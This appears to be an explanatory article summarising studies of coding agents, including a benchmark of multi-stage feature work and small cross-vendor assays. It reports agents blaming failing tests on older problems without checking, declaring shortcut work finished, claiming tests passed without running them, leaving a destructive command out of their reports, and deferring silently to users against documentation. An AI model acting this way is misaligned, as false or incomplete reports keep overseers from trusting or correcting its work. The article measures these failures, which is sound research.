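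When one of an agent's own tests was failing at the end of a stage, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem in 321 of 367 cases. Only 23 of these attributions came after the agent had run the same test on the code from before the stage to see whether it already failed.

We can use these numbers in the retention model to estimate what would happen if a company left all checking to such agents. The agents noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34, or about 3.5% of the stages that followed a failure. With q at 37.3% (the share of first stages that failed), d at 3.5% and no unrelated edits, retention would be 98.7%, and 36.5% of the kept changes would be defective. The study counted stages, not separate defects, so this is only an illustration.

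In 228 of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling, often because a required name was missing or had the wrong type. Real users would notice these faults immediately. When the new feature passed its final tests, the agent had broken the project's existing behaviour in only 3.3% of runs.

Hidden tests can be unfair if they check for something nobody asked for, but most of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined were real mistakes, typically wrong logic or a misread requirement. They looked at 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and its tests had passed, but the hidden ones failed. In 34 cases the requirements explicitly stated what the agent got wrong, and in another 12 it followed from them. The remaining 14 depended on knowledge of the existing project. An agent's own tests can miss a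 misread requirement because the agent can easily write the same mistake into them.

Three language models judged whether the agents had noticed earlier errors, and a researcher who independently labelled 60 of those stages agreed with them on 56. The benchmark comes mainly from Tencent, which also tested a model of its own, but that model came third and completed only about a third of the features. The agents were close to the state of the art in October 2026, though they didn't include the two leading models that Hong tested.

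### Why agents rarely took the shortcut in small tests

A set of small experiments from September 2026 gave more favourable results. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository had a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a check hidden from the agent. Parikh then compared the agent's changes on disk with its own report of them.

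The study covered 14 configurations, each combining a model with the software that runs it. In 12 attempts, most of them never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with their command logs and found runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command it had run, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Most configurations never did any of these things, but Gemini CLI did one of them in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2.

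The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. The software used to run a model can therefore affect how openly the agent reports a problem.

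This is compatible with the finding that 37.24% of work reports in real sessions contained an unfaithful claim, partly because the definitions differ. Parikh looked for a few specific kinds of misreporting, partly with fixed lists of phrases, whereas the 37.24% includes reports with any claim that went beyond the evidence. A long report also contains more statements that could be wrong than a short message about a small repair.

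The difficulty of the work matters as well, because an agent can falsely report success only if it has failed:

false reports of success = share of tasks that fail × share of failures reported as successes

An agent that reports half of its failures as successes makes a false report on 2% of tasks if it fails at 4%, and on 25% if it fails at half. In FEATUREARC, about 35% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing and the hidden tests of the new behaviour failing. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents then claimed to be finished, but any such claim would have been false, even if the agent reported its own test results accurately.

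Parikh's results also don't rule out a fairly high rate of false reports. An agent that misreported 22% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of making no false reports in 12 independent attempts. Parikh ran each scenario only three times, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are less informative than attempts at new ones.

Newer models may also report their work more honestly. The assays included Opus 5 and Fable 5, while the real sessions came from many users with various models. Opus 5 and Fable 5 already have newer versions. Testing this explanation would require giving old and new models the same long tasks.
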